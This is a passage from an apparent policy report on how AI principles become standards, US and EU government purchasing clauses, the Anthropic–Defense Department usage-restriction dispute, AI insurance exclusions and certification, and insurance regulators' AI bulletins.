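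Membership seems to matter more at the start, when the committee needs a first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies can offer their internal policies as a starting point, and that they can more easily follow a standard close to their own policies. The committee's 2024 dashboard showed that more than a third of its planned standards closely resembled international ones. Seven of the international texts had a named editor, and six of those editors represented companies.

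The dispute about risk also suggests that a definition can go unchallenged when potential critics are absent. The civil society groups in JTC 21 have no automatic right to join the international committee. An anonymous expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody at the international level had challenged the definition of risk until people in JTC 21 examined it because of the AI Act. The expert thought the international definition would have let companies weigh profit against human rights. This is one person's account, but the published international and European standards do define risk differently, which partly supports it.

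This evidence doesn't show why the draft of EN 18286 makes consultation with the people affected optional. Companies may have resisted a duty that would cost them money, or the committee may have followed the Act, which does not require consultation either. Both explanations are consistent with either membership count. The comments on each draft and the committee's replies could show which is right, but CEN and CENELEC treat their working documents as confidential.

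## Contract documents: government purchasing rules

Standards committees keep their working documents confidential, but governments publish many of their purchasing rules. In the United States, anyone can trace an AI principle from the document the president signs to the contract clause a supplier must accept, and compare the wording at each step.

### How a purchase binds a supplier

Purchasing rules are instructions to a government's own staff about what to put in their documents. They reach suppliers through the *solicitation*, or call for offers. A supplier that leaves out a required document can lose the bid before anyone looks at its product. The winner signs a contract whose clauses turn the buyer's requirements into promises. On delivery, the buyer checks the product against these promises and can refuse to accept or pay for it if it falls short. If a problem appears later, the buyer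 usually sends a written notice and allows some time to fix it, known as a cure period. If the problem remains, the buyer can withhold payment or terminate the contract. American agencies also consider a company's past performance when they award new contracts, so a termination can cost a supplier more than the contract was worth.

Some terms reach companies that have no contract with the government, because a *flow-down* clause obliges the main contractor to put the same terms into its subcontracts. Terms may also spread to ordinary customers if a supplier finds it cheaper to build one version for everyone. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, called a set of purchasing instructions the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the US government is the world's largest buyer of goods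 and services. But suppliers can also keep their government products separate. Anthropic, for example, offers national security agencies dedicated versions of its Claude models with fewer restrictions than the commercial ones.

### Two principles from the president

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models (LLMs) that federal agencies buy. Under *truth-seeking*, models "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under *ideological neutrality*, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

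These principles have little in common with the OECD's, which the United States also adopted. They use "shall" where the OECD uses "should", but they are no easier to test. They can also conflict. If one party disputes a well-established scientific finding, a model that states the finding plainly is truthful, but that party's supporters may consider it partisan. The order does not rank the two principles.

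The president's order bound agencies, not suppliers, and left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and operations. OMB had to give suppliers latitude and let them meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The order therefore allowed some substitution of documents for results from the start. It was firmer on enforcement, requiring contracts to make the supplier pay for removing a model if the agency terminated the contract for non-compliance.

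### OMB turns the principles into documents

OMB's director responded to the order with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats the two principles almost word for word but leaves out the order's one example of an ideological dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion. The omission makes the text more even-handed and less specific.

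Agencies must obtain "sufficient information from the vendor" to determine whether a model complies. The agency therefore makes the decision, but most of the evidence comes from the supplier. Every solicitation for an LLM must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
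- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which an email inbox is enough

Many developers already published some of this, so the minimum requirement probably changed little. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for enhanced documentation, including system prompts, the kinds of answers that filters block, and the methods and results of the supplier's bias tests. It can also ask about changes made to comply with another government's rules, so a company that modified its model for the EU AI Act might have to disclose that to an American buyer.

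OMB added a penalty by telling agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment". This wording helps an agency justify ending the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a problem. It also exposes suppliers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from companies that knowingly make false claims for payment. A supplier that knowingly overstated its bias testing to get paid could therefore owe those damages as well as lose the contract.

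OMB's guidance sets no accuracy score, names no test of neutrality and does not define ideology. Crowell & Moring point out that it forbids no particular model. It exempts national security systems and does not require agencies to apply its terms to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The Energy Department writes a clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), acquisition letter AL 2026-05, tells the department's contracting officers, who sign its contracts, how to apply the memorandum. It came out on 8 May, eight weeks after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. The letter has a clause attached, which officers must put into new contracts.

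| Subject | OMB memorandum | Energy Department clause |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Models "shall be truthful" | The supplier warrants "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers |
| Neutrality | No intentional partisan judgments, unless users asked for them or can readily see them | Default answers must not favour any party, ideology or viewpoint |
| Bias tests | Agencies may ask for the supplier's results | The supplier must test, recheck compliance every year and summarise the results on request |
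| User complaints | A contact point at the supplier | The supplier must also handle complaints and summarise them for the government on request |
| Non-compliance | Termination if the supplier refuses to correct it | Notice and a cure period, then withheld payment, suspension, a poor performance record or termination |

The change in the truthfulness duty is a clear case of substitution. A supplier that chose its data carefully and ran suitable benchmarks could deliver a model that gets facts wrong without breaching the warranty. If the department gives notice of repeated inaccuracies, however, the supplier must take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense.

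The clause is stricter than the order on neutrality. The order targets judgments that developers encode intentionally, whereas the clause lets the Energy Department object to a systematic slant whatever its cause. The clause also drops the order's exception for judgments that users can readily see. A supplier that published a slanted system prompt might satisfy the order but would still breach the clause if the model's default answers favoured one side.

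The department also covered subjects that the two principles omit. Suppliers must test for demographic bias as well as political bias, and must treat a model's outputs as advisory. Before issuing a solicitation, the office that wants the system must assess its effects on civil rights and privacy, as well as the design of its human oversight. These additions resemble the OECD's principles on fairness and oversight more than anything in the executive order, so turning principles into contract terms can restore content as well as lose it.

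The letter leaves several hard choices open. It calls for solicitations to include minimum accuracy thresholds but gives no figures. Bias tests must use suites that are "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined", so it is unclear who writes the tests. The letter applies only where AI is a "predominant function" of the purchase, while OMB also wanted information about models built into other software. For now, it excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, because officials have not worked out how to apply the policy to research.

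The clause flows down to subcontractors at every tier, but a small company that builds a tool on another firm's model may have no power to make that firm accept the terms. OMB had recognised this problem, noting that what a reseller can find out depends on whether the developer will cooperate.

### Who checks the supplier

The most detailed criticism of OMB's approach comes from Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which has lobbied OMB for stricter purchasing rules. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that suppliers evaluate themselves. They choose what to put in a model card and can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which the industry often develops. She says that OMB's earlier purchasing memorandum required independent evaluation and that M-26-04 does not mention it. More than 20 public procurement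 professionals she interviewed agreed that AI purchases need robust, independent evaluation.

Hickok's main example is Grok, xAI's model. Her organisation and others warned OMB that Grok had produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points, and argued that buying it violated the executive order. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. The model card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias", an omission that OMB's minimum requirements allow. The case also shows the limits of contract texts as evidence, since a neutrality clause records only the supplier's promise. Tests of the model's answers are needed to show whether the supplier kept that promise, and studies of agencies' compliance are needed to show whether anyone at the agency read the model card.

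Hickok also objects that complaints usually go only to the supplier, which has a conflict of interest, but OMB told agencies to create their own process for staff to report bad outputs as well. Her other concern is that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". This objection had more force in March than it does now, because several of the cheap introductory deals have since ended and OMB's terms apply to new orders.

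There is a reasonable case for OMB's instruction to avoid demanding "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". The weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and they are usually a developer's most valuable secret. A leak could allow a competitor or a foreign government to copy the model. A purchasing official would also learn little from the weights, because nobody can detect a political slant by reading billions of numbers. Testing the model's answers is cheaper and more informative. But the case is much weaker for the sources of training data or the questions used in bias tests, which a supplier could describe without giving the model away. It also depends on someone other than the supplier doing the testing.

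Price affects enforcement too. Federal News Network reported in December 2025 that 43 agencies had signed up for deals offering leading models for a dollar or less. Withholding payment is no threat at that price, so agencies had to rely on termination and the supplier's reputation. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that Anthropic moved to charging for use, at a 40% discount, in October 2026. OpenAI had done the same a month earlier. Agencies now have real payments to withhold, although many also depend more on the models than they did a year ago.

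### The government-wide clause of 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, so its terms apply more widely than the Energy Department's. In March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which contracting officers "must insert" in contracts for AI. The law firm Jenner & Block noted that the draft would have banned foreign AI systems and their components, and overridden suppliers' conflicting terms of service.

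After criticism from industry, GSA issued a second draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the "unbiased AI principles" were still among the main complaints from companies such as Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. GSA released the final text in late September.

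| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | "Unbiased AI principles", with a ban on embedding partisan judgments | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective; the ban is gone |
| Suspension | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Subcontractors | Companies with certain roles anywhere in the supply chain | Companies that handle government data |
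| Checks on subcontractors | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" |

*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) described how far the June draft's flow-down would have reached. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes Nvidia's argument for the narrower version, that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That argument is sensible for data security, the clause's main subject, but less convincing for bias, because a developer can bias a model without ever handling government data.

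GSA's clause has dropped almost all of the supplier's neutrality duties, but the government reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. Suppliers have seven days to report material changes that increase bias or weaken safeguards. The vagueness now favours the buyer, which can suspend a model without having said in advance what it would find unacceptable. Agencies that use the clause may also need a separate neutrality term to satisfy OMB.

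GSA also weakened one of the order's penalties. After a termination for cause, a supplier's liability for the cost of removing its model cannot exceed 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the government could recover at most $500,000, even if moving to another model cost $1 million.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing regulations that staff can apply before formal rulemaking. GSA can withdraw it or make it permanent after another round of public comment. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, adds that GSA planned to include it in its main schedule of commercial contracts in November.

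### The same instrument under two administrations

Under President Biden, OMB used memoranda to promote different principles. M-24-10, issued in March 2024, covered agencies' use of AI and set minimum practices for systems that affect people's rights or safety. For systems that affect rights, agencies had to assess the impact on equity and fairness, reduce algorithmic discrimination and consult the communities affected. That autumn, M-24-18 applied this approach to purchasing so that agencies would get the information they needed from suppliers.

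The Trump administration replaced both memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21, which covers agencies' use of AI, merged the two categories into "high-impact AI". It kept impact assessments, testing before deployment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal, but dropped the separate duty to assess equity. M-25-22, which covers purchasing, put more weight on competition, American-made AI and the government's rights over its data. M-26-04 later added requirements for truth-seeking and neutrality.

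Much of the purchasing process stayed the same after these changes. Agencies still assess impacts, request documents from suppliers and write terms into contracts. The meaning of bias changed more. In 2024 the main concern was unequal treatment of the people a system affects, such as applicants for benefits, while the 2025 order is mainly about political slant in a model's answers to users. A system that ranks benefit claims could be politically neutral and still reject one group's valid claims more often.

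Governments can change purchasing rules quickly because the changes need no legislation. This helps them respond to new technology, but a principle can also lose its force after an election. Suppliers have less reason to redesign a product around a duty that may last only a few years, and may prefer to add documents they can easily replace.

### The EU's model clauses

European public buyers can use voluntary model contractual clauses for AI, which grew out of terms the City of Amsterdam wrote for its own purchases. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025, but the clauses do not represent the Commission's official position.

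The version for high-risk systems copies the AI Act's essential requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity, into the contract as promises by the supplier. A lighter version has similar terms for systems not classified as high-risk. Buyers can therefore extend the Act's duties to products that it barely regulates. They can also impose the high-risk duties before the law requires them, which matters more now that the EU has postponed those duties until at least December 2027.

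One clause goes beyond the duties the Act places on suppliers. It requires the supplier to help the buyer explain individual results to the people affected, including the main factors behind them. In the social housing example, the city could then explain the result to a rejected applicant, and could no longer claim that only the supplier understood the ranking.

The model clauses share some weaknesses with the standards. Buyer and supplier have to agree on the required level of accuracy and write it into an annex, so a city without technical staff may accept the supplier's figures. The clauses also leave payment, acceptance and liability to the main contract, so a buyer that attaches them to a weak contract gets detailed duties with hardly any penalty for breach. The American texts do nearly the opposite, attaching strong remedies to undefined principles.

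There is little public evidence of how often authorities use the European clauses, which set out what a careful buyer could ask for. Authorities do not have to report using them, and the EU's tender database contains notices rather than signed contracts.

### When the supplier sets the limits

Suppliers also write principles into contracts, usually through their acceptable use policies. The biggest dispute over such terms is between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

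The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over restrictions on the use of Claude. Anthropic's policy for defence users allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

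When Anthropic still refused in February, the government designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage or spy on defence systems. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using its products. These steps went much further than buying from another supplier, the usual remedy for a failed negotiation. Anthropic had offered to help the department switch.

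The restrictions were weaker in practice than the dispute suggests. The court found that they were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude, so even the full contract would not show whether the military had respected the ban on surveillance.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues against such limits for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. A military that relies on a system cannot plan properly if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Another argument is democratic: elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight wars. The best reply is that a "lawful" use standard offers little protection where the law does not yet address what the technology can do, and that a supplier may know better than its customer when a product is likely to fail.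 This reply supports a supplier's freedom to refuse a sale, but not a right to keep the contract on its own terms, which Anthropic did not claim.

Courts have split on the government's response. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the response was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but accepted that the department can choose its own suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on a separate designation under a different law. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

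On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Civilian agencies have meanwhile kept buying from Anthropic, and GSA signed its expanded agreement with the company a month after the appeals ruling. GSA's new clause overrides a supplier's policies and terms of service where they conflict with it. A usage limit conflicts with the clause only if the limit would take away a right that the contract gives the government, so the outcome of the next dispute may depend on how broadly the contract describes what the agency is buying.

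## Insurance policy wording and insurers' filings

An insurance policy is a contract, and the insurer writes most of it. The insurer can use the policy's terms to influence how a company uses AI, or it can decline to cover AI at all. American insurers have to file many of their standard wordings with state regulators, so outsiders can read those wordings even though they rarely see the policy a particular company holds.

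### How an insurer can govern conduct

Insurance can make people less careful, because someone else pays when things go wrong. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers have several ways to counteract it, most of which Trout (2025) sets out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* For a shop with a customer service chatbot, they might look like this:

| Tool | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Questions at application | The insurer asks how the shop tests the chatbot and who can switch it off |
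| Price | The premium is lower if staff check a sample of answers every week |
| Deductible | The shop pays the first $20,000 of any claim |
| Condition of cover | A person must approve refunds above $500 |
| Exclusion | The policy does not cover medical advice |
| Inspection | The insurer tests the chatbot during the year |
| Claims handling | The insurer refuses a claim if the shop had stopped requiring approval for refunds |

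Insurers can also study accidents and spread safer methods. From the 1980s, American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled their confidential claims records and drew best practices from them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors who adopted the practices paid 15–25% less for insurance, and that deaths under anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better drugs and equipment probably also helped.

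Cristian Trout, lead author on both works, is employed by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. He has a commercial interest in the idea that insurers can make AI safer, although he documents many cases where insurers failed to reduce harm.

### Why AI makes this harder

To govern its customers' conduct, an insurer needs data on past losses, a way to observe how careful each one is, and enough market power to charge careless customers more without losing them to a competitor.

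Data on AI losses are scarce. In October 2026 the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The data also age quickly. Trout and his co-authors report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, so one year's claims are of little use in predicting the next year's.

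The available data are limited and mixed. AIUC estimates that recorded incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, although Trout and colleagues consider the figures too noisy for strong conclusions. But the worst individual losses have grown, from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to recent lawsuits over deaths.

AI losses can also occur together. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers in the same week. An insurer can survive a few large claims if most of its customers make few or no claims that year, but not if they all claim at once.

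Insurers can't easily tell how carefully a customer manages its AI. Two systems can look identical on an application form even if only one has good filters and a person monitoring it, and the customer may change its model a month after the policy starts. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. This suggests that underwriters are too optimistic but does not prove it, because the surveys asked different people different questions.

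Competition limits what an insurer can demand. A company that dislikes a long technical test can go to an insurer that asks only for a two-page form. Insurers could agree on minimum requirements and pool their claims data, but competition law restricts such agreements, and many insurers prefer to keep their data to themselves.

### The Verisk exclusions

Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses involving AI on the same terms as any others. Lawyers call this "silent AI", a term Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* In January 2026 the data company Verisk gave insurers three optional forms that address AI explicitly. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the wording that most American insurers use for general liability, the basic policy that covers a business against claims by outsiders. The office is unrelated to the international standards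 body also known as ISO.

General liability insurance has two main parts. Coverage A pays for injuries to people and damage to property. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, false statements about a competitor's products and copying another company's advertisement. Each of Verisk's forms is an *endorsement*, a page that changes the policy it is attached to.

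PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints all three. They all define generative AI as a machine-based learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", but they differ in which losses they exclude.

Suppose a furniture shop asks a chatbot to write an advertisement, which falsely states that a competitor's cots failed a safety test. The competitor sues. The shop also uses the chatbot to write assembly instructions, which leave out a bolt, and a child is hurt when a cot collapses.

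| Form attached | What it changes | Claim over the advertisement | Claim over the cot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Normally covered | Normally covered |
| CG 40 47 | Coverages A and B | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | Coverage B only | Excluded | Still covered |
| CG 35 08 | A separate policy part for products and completed work | Unaffected | Excluded under that part |

CG 35 08 excludes only bodily injury and property damage, so it does not affect the advertising claim, which the shop would make under its general liability policy.

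The result is less certain if an employee rewrote the advertisement. The forms exclude injury "arising out of" generative AI, and MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* cites lawyers who say this phrase requires only some causal connection. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. The shop could reply that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover, a principle the law firm Jones Day stresses in *"A-Eye" on Coverage*. A lawyer told Insurance Journal that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret the AI exclusions.

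The three forms impose no duties on the shop, such as testing the chatbot, reviewing its text or keeping records. A shop that checks every advertisement therefore loses the same cover as one that checks none. The forms omit AI principles entirely, but Verisk wrote them to let insurers avoid a risk they had not priced and never presented them as a safety code.

The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion of AI-related losses for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors. The exclusion defines AI almost exactly as the OECD does, including the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives". The EU also uses that definition to decide which systems the AI Act regulates.

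An applicant who missed out on a home because a city's housing software ranked them unfairly would probably sue the company that sold it for discrimination or financial loss. General liability policies rarely cover such claims, so Verisk's forms would change little for the company. It would turn to its professional liability policy, but Berkley's exclusion could remove that cover because its definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion also applies to the company's internal policies on AI and to breaches of its legal duties on AI.

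### What the filings show

An *admitted* insurer, which holds a state licence, generally has to file new policy wording with the state's regulator before using it. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, searched these filings for generative AI exclusions. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the company found 4,078 state-level records up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one.

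An "in force" record means that an insurer may attach the exclusion to policies in that state. The insurer could attach it to every policy it sells there or to none. One insurer filing the same form in 40 states could also account for 40 records. The headline of a second article by Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, therefore misreads the data.

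The article counts AIG among the large insurers that had filed exclusions by April 2026, as evidence that "adoption moved quickly". But AIG told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had "no plans to implement them at this time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

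The filings can also understate how widely insurers use AI exclusions, because the count omits insurers outside the admitted market, which often cover unusual risks. A lawyer at Clyde & Co quoted in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* expected the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of take-up. Trout and colleagues want regulators to collect the number of AI policies in force, along with premiums and losses. A similar count of exclusions attached to policies would show how widely they are used.

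Lam defends exclusions by arguing that without them an underwriter might refuse to insure a customer at all. This is plausible for a company whose main product is a chatbot. For an ordinary business, Marsh's argument is better. It says AI will soon be so common in normal work that nobody can separate it from the other causes of a loss. A broad exclusion could then remove much of the cover the business thought it had bought.

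### Cover tied to a standard

Some companies sell the cover that these exclusions take away. AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls for AI agents in six areas. arc42's *AIUC-1* describes them, and they can be matched roughly to the OECD principles:

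| Area of AIUC-1 | Closest OECD principle |
|---|---|
| Security, safety, reliability | Systems that work properly and safely |
| Accountability, including logs and human oversight | Accountability, and human oversight under the second principle |
| Data and privacy | Privacy, under the second principle |
| Society, including norms, ethics and legal requirements | Parts of the first two principles |

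Neither fairness nor transparency has its own area. This is to be expected, since an insurer's costs come mainly from leaks, errors and lawsuits. Trout and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents include broad social harms that are "of no interest to insurers", since nobody can sue over them. People who never learn that software treated them unfairly are also unlikely to make a claim.

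AIUC-1 tests the product, which makes it stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, another standard an underwriter might consider. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser reports in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. Outside firms review the documents and controls of the company being certified.

Zeltser also finds weaknesses in the standard. It does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which product to certify and can leave out a riskier one. The seller also chooses and pays its auditor. For some of the controls on safety and society, documents alone are enough, so a seller can easily substitute documents for practice in the areas closest to ethics.

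His main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave inflated ratings to companies that paid them. AIUC's founders answer that lenient certificates would cost them money when certified agents caused losses. This gives AIUC more reason to be strict than an ordinary auditor has, but how much more depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that traditional insurers back AIUC's policies.

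The ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks and financial losses from false answers. AIUC claimed it was the first of its kind, which is true at most for policies on AI agents. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, and Armilla, which arranges cover through Lloyd's, had already introduced insurance for generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* mentions both.

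Testudo, a start-up, offered coverage without "invasive, time-consuming audits" to businesses that use generative AI. This would cover losses that other policies exclude, but the insurer would know little about how its customers behave. Mosaic, which insures some AI-enhanced software, declined to cover large language models and called them "a black box", according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*.

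The law firm Fenwick writes in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that dedicated AI cover is not yet widely adopted. Sellers of this cover have published forecasts of demand but no loss figures that would show whether certified systems cause less harm than uncertified ones.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance because its insurers also had to price the risks of a fast-changing technology with little data. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) describes the early hope that lower premiums would reward companies for better security.

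The best example of success is multi-factor authentication, which insurers came to demand as a minimum condition of cover. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks in the 2010s with making such measures normal. But Trout and colleagues argue that competition for customers had kept requirements weak, and that earlier demands might have limited the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. Software companies and regulators were also promoting multi-factor authentication, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement insurers caused.

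Insurers can also reduce their costs more cheaply by making their customers harder to sue. Trout cites *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), which found that insurers reduced companies' liability by hiring lawyers who kept damaging information secret. This secrecy can increase harm because other companies cannot learn what caused a breach. Talesh similarly found that employment insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits and put less effort into making workplaces fairer. Insurers can thus spread the procedures that courts later accept as signs of compliance, which adds another mechanism to Edelman's theory.

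Insurance also left most of the cost of cyberattacks uncovered. In the average breach, cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses, and across the economy insurance pays for between 1% and 10%. Insurers therefore have limited reason to prevent the losses they don't cover.

Multi-factor authentication suited insurers because an underwriter can check it with one question and it clearly prevents losses. Some AI controls are similar, such as giving an agent access only to the tools and data it needs. Fairness has no equivalent control, because someone must first choose how to measure it.

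### Do exclusions make companies more careful?

A company that has to pay for its own accidents has a reason to avoid them. Trout and colleagues accept this argument and regard exclusions as a healthy correction, though one that leaves businesses without cover they need. How well this incentive works depends on whether the company could pay.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm, and a $20,000 safety test would halve that chance. The test prevents $25,000 of expected harm, so it is worth running. Whether the company benefits from running it depends on who pays for the harm:

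| Situation | Company's expected saving from the test | Worth $20,000 to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| No cover, and it can pay $5 million | $25,000 | Yes |
| No cover, and it has only $500,000 | $2,500 | No |
| Full cover, with a premium that reflects the test | $25,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, with the same premium for everyone | $0 | No |

An exclusion therefore works better on large companies than on small ones, which can go bankrupt and leave the injured person with most of the loss. For a small company, insurance works better than an exclusion, but only if the insurer can check that the test took place and lowers the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot observe how careful a large company is, removing cover may well make that company more careful.

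Exclusions also influence a company's behavior only if the company knows about them. Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow cover through definitions and revised forms, and a customer may not notice until it makes a claim. Exclusions may even discourage companies from keeping detailed logs of their AI use, which the OECD recommends in its accountability principle. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and such logs give it evidence for refusing to pay.

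Trout thinks insurers could help most with rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, where a developer could not pay for the damage and is likely to underestimate the risk. He proposes a law that would require the few companies building the most advanced AI to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from a mutual insurer that they own together. Each member would then have a financial reason to watch the others. He doubts that the companies will do this voluntarily, because overconfident companies tend to buy too little insurance.

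## Case histories: how sector regulators applied the principles

Insurers use AI to decide whom to insure, what to charge and which claims to investigate. American state regulators supervise these decisions, and since 2020 they have turned a version of the OECD principles into questions that examiners can ask insurers. Regulators of medical devices and of Singapore's financial firms started with similar lists of principles but ended up making quite different demands.

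### American insurers: from five principles to an examination

Each American state regulates insurance through its own commissioner. The commissioners agree on common texts through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which cannot make law. In August 2020 the NAIC adopted five principles for AI: it should be fair and ethical; accountable; compliant with the law; transparent; and secure, safe and robust. The NAIC acknowledged building on the OECD principles, and it kept their term "AI actors" and their use of "should".

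The NAIC principles are more specific than the OECD's in two places. They call on insurers to avoid *proxy discrimination*, which means using a seemingly neutral factor, such as a postcode, that stands in for race or another protected characteristic. They also say consumers should have a way to ask about an AI-driven decision, have it reviewed and seek a remedy, whereas the OECD principles call only for people to get the information they need to challenge a decision.

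That December, the NAIC (2023) adopted a model bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*. A bulletin is a letter in which a commissioner explains how existing law applies, and each state can issue the model text under its own name. The model text starts from the principle that a decision made with AI must comply with the same insurance laws as any other decision. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* quotes Maryland's commissioner, Kathleen Birrane, reminding colleagues that it was only "an interpretive bulletin".

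Under the model bulletin, every insurer should have a written programme for using AI responsibly. The programme should put senior managers in charge, cover data quality and testing, and include a process for telling consumers that AI is in use. Insurers that buy models should seek contract terms that let them audit the supplier. The bulletin encourages tests for errors and bias but does not prescribe any. An insurer can show that it obeys the law in some other way.

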